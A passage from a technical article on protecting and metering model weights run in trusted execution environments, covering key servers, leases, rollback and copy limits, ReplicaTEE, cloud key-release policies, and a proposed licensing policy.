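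| The key server fails | Restarts still work | Restarts fail, but running copies continue |
| The developer withdraws permission | The customer can still restart the program | The next start fails |

Requesting the key again at every start doesn't prevent rollback by itself, but it involves the developer's server each time, so the server can send the current balance with the key.

To limit copies as well, the server has to attach a lease to the key, as LLD does to permission to run, and count every unexpired lease as a running copy.

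Relying on a key server reduces availability. A server that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and any machine that crashes during those hours stays down until the server returns. A power cut in a data centre can also cause hundreds of machines to request keys at once. A customer without a network connection must seal the key instead.

### Why withdrawing permission doesn't recall a key

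Once an enclave has the key, the key server can't take it back. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* illustrates this with an encrypted disk. AWS's key service, KMS, holds a master key, which encrypts the *data key* that encrypts the disk. When a virtual machine attaches the disk, AWS decrypts the data key and keeps it in the server's hardware. If the owner then makes the master key unusable, the machine can still read and write the disk. It loses access only when somebody detaches the disk and tries to reattach it, because AWS then needs the master key to decrypt the data key again.

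An enclave that has sealed its key never needs the key server again, so for that enclave the change never takes effect.

According to Microsoft, Azure Key Vault still releases expired keys so that owners can recover old data. A developer who wants to stop releases has to disable the key rather than set an expiry date.

Three measures limit the damage, and each covers a different part of it.

*Key rotation* protects new material. If the developer encrypts the next version of the weights under a new key, a customer with the old key can't decrypt it, but can still decrypt a saved copy of the old weights. Replacing only the master key doesn't stop an enclave that already has the data key from decrypting the weights.

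A *lease* limits how long an attested program can keep a released key in memory. The program erases the key when the lease ends, so the developer can withdraw access by refusing to renew the lease. This works only if the program has a trustworthy clock and hasn't sealed a copy of the key that it can open without a new lease.

A *minimum-version rule* stops the server from giving the key to a program with a known bug. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* includes a policy that requires an SGX security version greater than 1. The rule applies only to new key releases. If version 1 sealed the key before the developer found the bug, the customer can keep running version 1 with that sealed file. The developer therefore also has to rotate the key, encrypting the next weights under a new one that only fixed versions can get.

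### The key server can be rolled back too

A key server that enforces these rules has state of its own. If it runs in a TEE on somebody else's machine, the host can attack it the same way the customer attacks the metered model. The host can restore an old release count to allow more copies, an old revocation list to readmit a customer whose licence the developer has withdrawn, or an old policy to readmit a program with a known bug.

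*ReplicaTEE* (Soriente, Karame and colleagues, 2018) describes a key server that resists this. The design is meant to let cloud companies add and remove enclaves as demand changes, without the application's owner being online to attest each one. A shorter article by the same group, *Seamless Provisioning and Decommissioning of Trusted Execution Environment-based Applications in the Cloud*, explains why a single enclave can't safely serve as the key server. If it fails, nobody can start new copies of the application, and if the host forks it, the limit on copies no longer holds.

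In ReplicaTEE, a few *management enclaves* handle attestation and keys, with one acting as master. They keep their records on a separate group of 2*f* + 1 storage machines, which gives correct answers even if an attacker controls *f* of them.

1. The owner attests a management enclave and gives it the application's hash, its secret key and the largest number of copies that may run. The owner can then go offline.
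2. When the cloud company starts a new copy, the master attests it and stores a record that marks it as waiting.
3. The master reads the records and counts the running copies. It includes those that the cloud company has asked to stop, because the company may not have stopped them.
4. If the count is below the limit, the master sends the copy the key and the end time of its lease.
5. The master marks the copy as running.

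If the master crashes between the last two steps, its successor finds the copy still waiting and sends the same key to the same copy, which does no harm.

With three storage machines, a release took about 270 ms, and the system could handle 85 a second. Attestation took about 260 ms of that, not counting the time to contact Intel's attestation service, and updating the records took 10 ms, so keeping a reliable count adds little time to a release. At 85 releases a second, 1,000 machines restarting after a power cut would all have their keys in about 12 seconds.

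The published protocol appears to have a gap when two management enclaves both act as master. The storage offers plain reads and writes, and each write replaces an application's whole record. Suppose the limit is two copies. Master A reads a record that lists only copy 1, marked as waiting, and the host pauses A. Master B takes over, starts copy 1, and then admits and starts copy 2. The host then resumes A, which marks copy 1 as running in its old record and writes that record back, erasing copy 2 from storage. The system will now start a third copy. Copy 2 gets no renewal and stops when its lease ends, but the host can repeat the attack before then. A storage service that rejects writes based on an outdated record, as Nimble does with its position check, would close the gap.

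The design's leases rely on SGX's trusted time service, which Intel has withdrawn. Soriente and colleagues also argue that attackers will find it hard to take over the storage machines because customers can't run code on them. This argument is reasonable for malware, but it doesn't cover a dishonest cloud company that runs all the machines.

Even permitted copies can together exceed a limit if each keeps its own count, so Soriente and colleagues let applications keep a shared count in the same storage. In their test, an encryption service that limited requests this way ran about as fast as the ordinary version.

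### What the cloud key services can check

Azure, Google Cloud and AWS let a customer attach attestation conditions to a key. The documented conditions compare claims about the program, platform and machine with values the customer chooses.

| Condition | Azure | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular program | Enclave hash or container policy hash | Container image digest | Enclave image hash |
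| A particular machine | Virtual machine ID | Instance ID | ID of the instance that started the enclave |
| A minimum version | Yes, but the documents conflict | For Google's system image | Only by listing the accepted hashes |
| A limit on releases | No | No | No |
| A limit on running copies | No | No | No |
| The latest saved state | No | No | No |
| A lease on the released key | No | No | No |

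A key-release policy that names one machine comes closest to limiting copies, but it doesn't control what runs on that machine. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* page, PCR4 identifies the instance that started the enclave, so two enclaves started from one instance have the same PCR4 value. For whole virtual machines with a NitroTPM, AWS's virtual TPM, PCR4 instead measures the boot process. A developer who copies a PCR4 check from one product to the other would check the wrong thing.

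Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* includes a restart-policy condition that can require that a program not restart automatically when it stops. The condition doesn't prevent an operator from starting another machine with the same program.

Version rules need care on all three services. AWS recommends checking the account role and the certificate that signed the enclave, because such a policy keeps working after an update. But the policy also accepts every old version signed with that certificate, including those with known bugs. Google marks its supported system images as STABLE for about six months and can remove the mark early after a serious vulnerability. Automatic removal at the end of that period starts only in April 2027. On Azure, Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* lists "greater" among the operators but also describes "equals" as the only one allowed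 at first, so a developer should test that Key Vault refuses an old version.

Sample policies can be too weak to use unchanged. The sample in Microsoft's guide requires only a genuine SEV-SNP machine that meets Azure's standards, and doesn't check which program the machine runs. Access permissions restrict the release to one machine's account, but whoever controls that machine can change its software. The sample also marks the policy as mutable, so an administrator may be able to replace it later. AWS's default key policy gives the owner's account full access, which AWS recommends narrowing. If a broader rule still allows ordinary decryption, anyone it covers can obtain the key without attestation.

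AWS key policies come close to checking saved state. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* describes conditions on custom measurements as well as the standard ones, and an enclave could record a hash of its state in a custom measurement. But the developer would have to change the key policy after every save. AWS also logs the measurements in each attested request, so a developer can notice an unusual number of key releases, but only after they have happened.

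The developer can add the missing rules by running a small key server. The cloud service holds the master key and releases it only to the approved build of this server, which then decides on each customer's request. Google Cloud supports a similar arrangement, in which an outside server requires an attestation token that names the server as its audience and includes the server's nonce.

### A policy for the metered model

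For a customer whose server is online, the developer's key server could apply these rules.

| Rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Program | A build on the approved list, with debugging off |
| Version | At least the first version without known serious bugs |
| Machine | The processor registered for this licence |
| Nonce | New for each request, and valid for 30 seconds |
| Copies | At most two unexpired leases per licence |
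| Lease | One hour, renewed every 15 minutes |
| Balance | Held by the key server and handed out in blocks of 1,000 tokens |
| Key | Kept only in the enclave's memory and erased when the lease ends |
| Missing record | Refuse the request |

The key server records the enclave's public key and lease expiry before it sends the wrapped key. If the reply gets lost, the enclave requests the key again with the same public key, and the server repeats the release without counting another copy. The server updates its records only if they haven't changed since it read them. If the server runs in another company's cloud, it keeps its records in a service such as Nimble.

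The policy allows up to two copies so that a customer whose server crashes just after a renewal doesn't have to wait an hour for the old lease to end. A second copy can't increase the number of tokens, since both draw on the same balance. If the network fails, a running enclave keeps the key for at least 45 minutes, but it can answer only until its current block of tokens runs out. The developer can give larger blocks to customers with unreliable connections.

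Suppose the customer restores last week's disk and starts three copies. The disk holds the encrypted weights but no balance, so restoring it does not bring back an old balance. Two copies get the key and share the current balance, and the server refuses the third. If the developer then withdraws the licence, the server stops renewing, and both copies erase the key within about an hour.

A customer without a connection needs a different policy. The key server checks the program, version and processor, records the release, and sends the key only once per licence. The enclave seals the key to its exact build and uses the TPM to protect its token balance. If the customer reports a broken server, a person at the developer must approve a second release, because the old server may still work. The developer can't recall the key but can refuse to sign the next purchase, and the enclave then stops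 when its balance runs out. Selling a month's tokens at a time therefore limits a customer who has been cut off to about a month of normal use.
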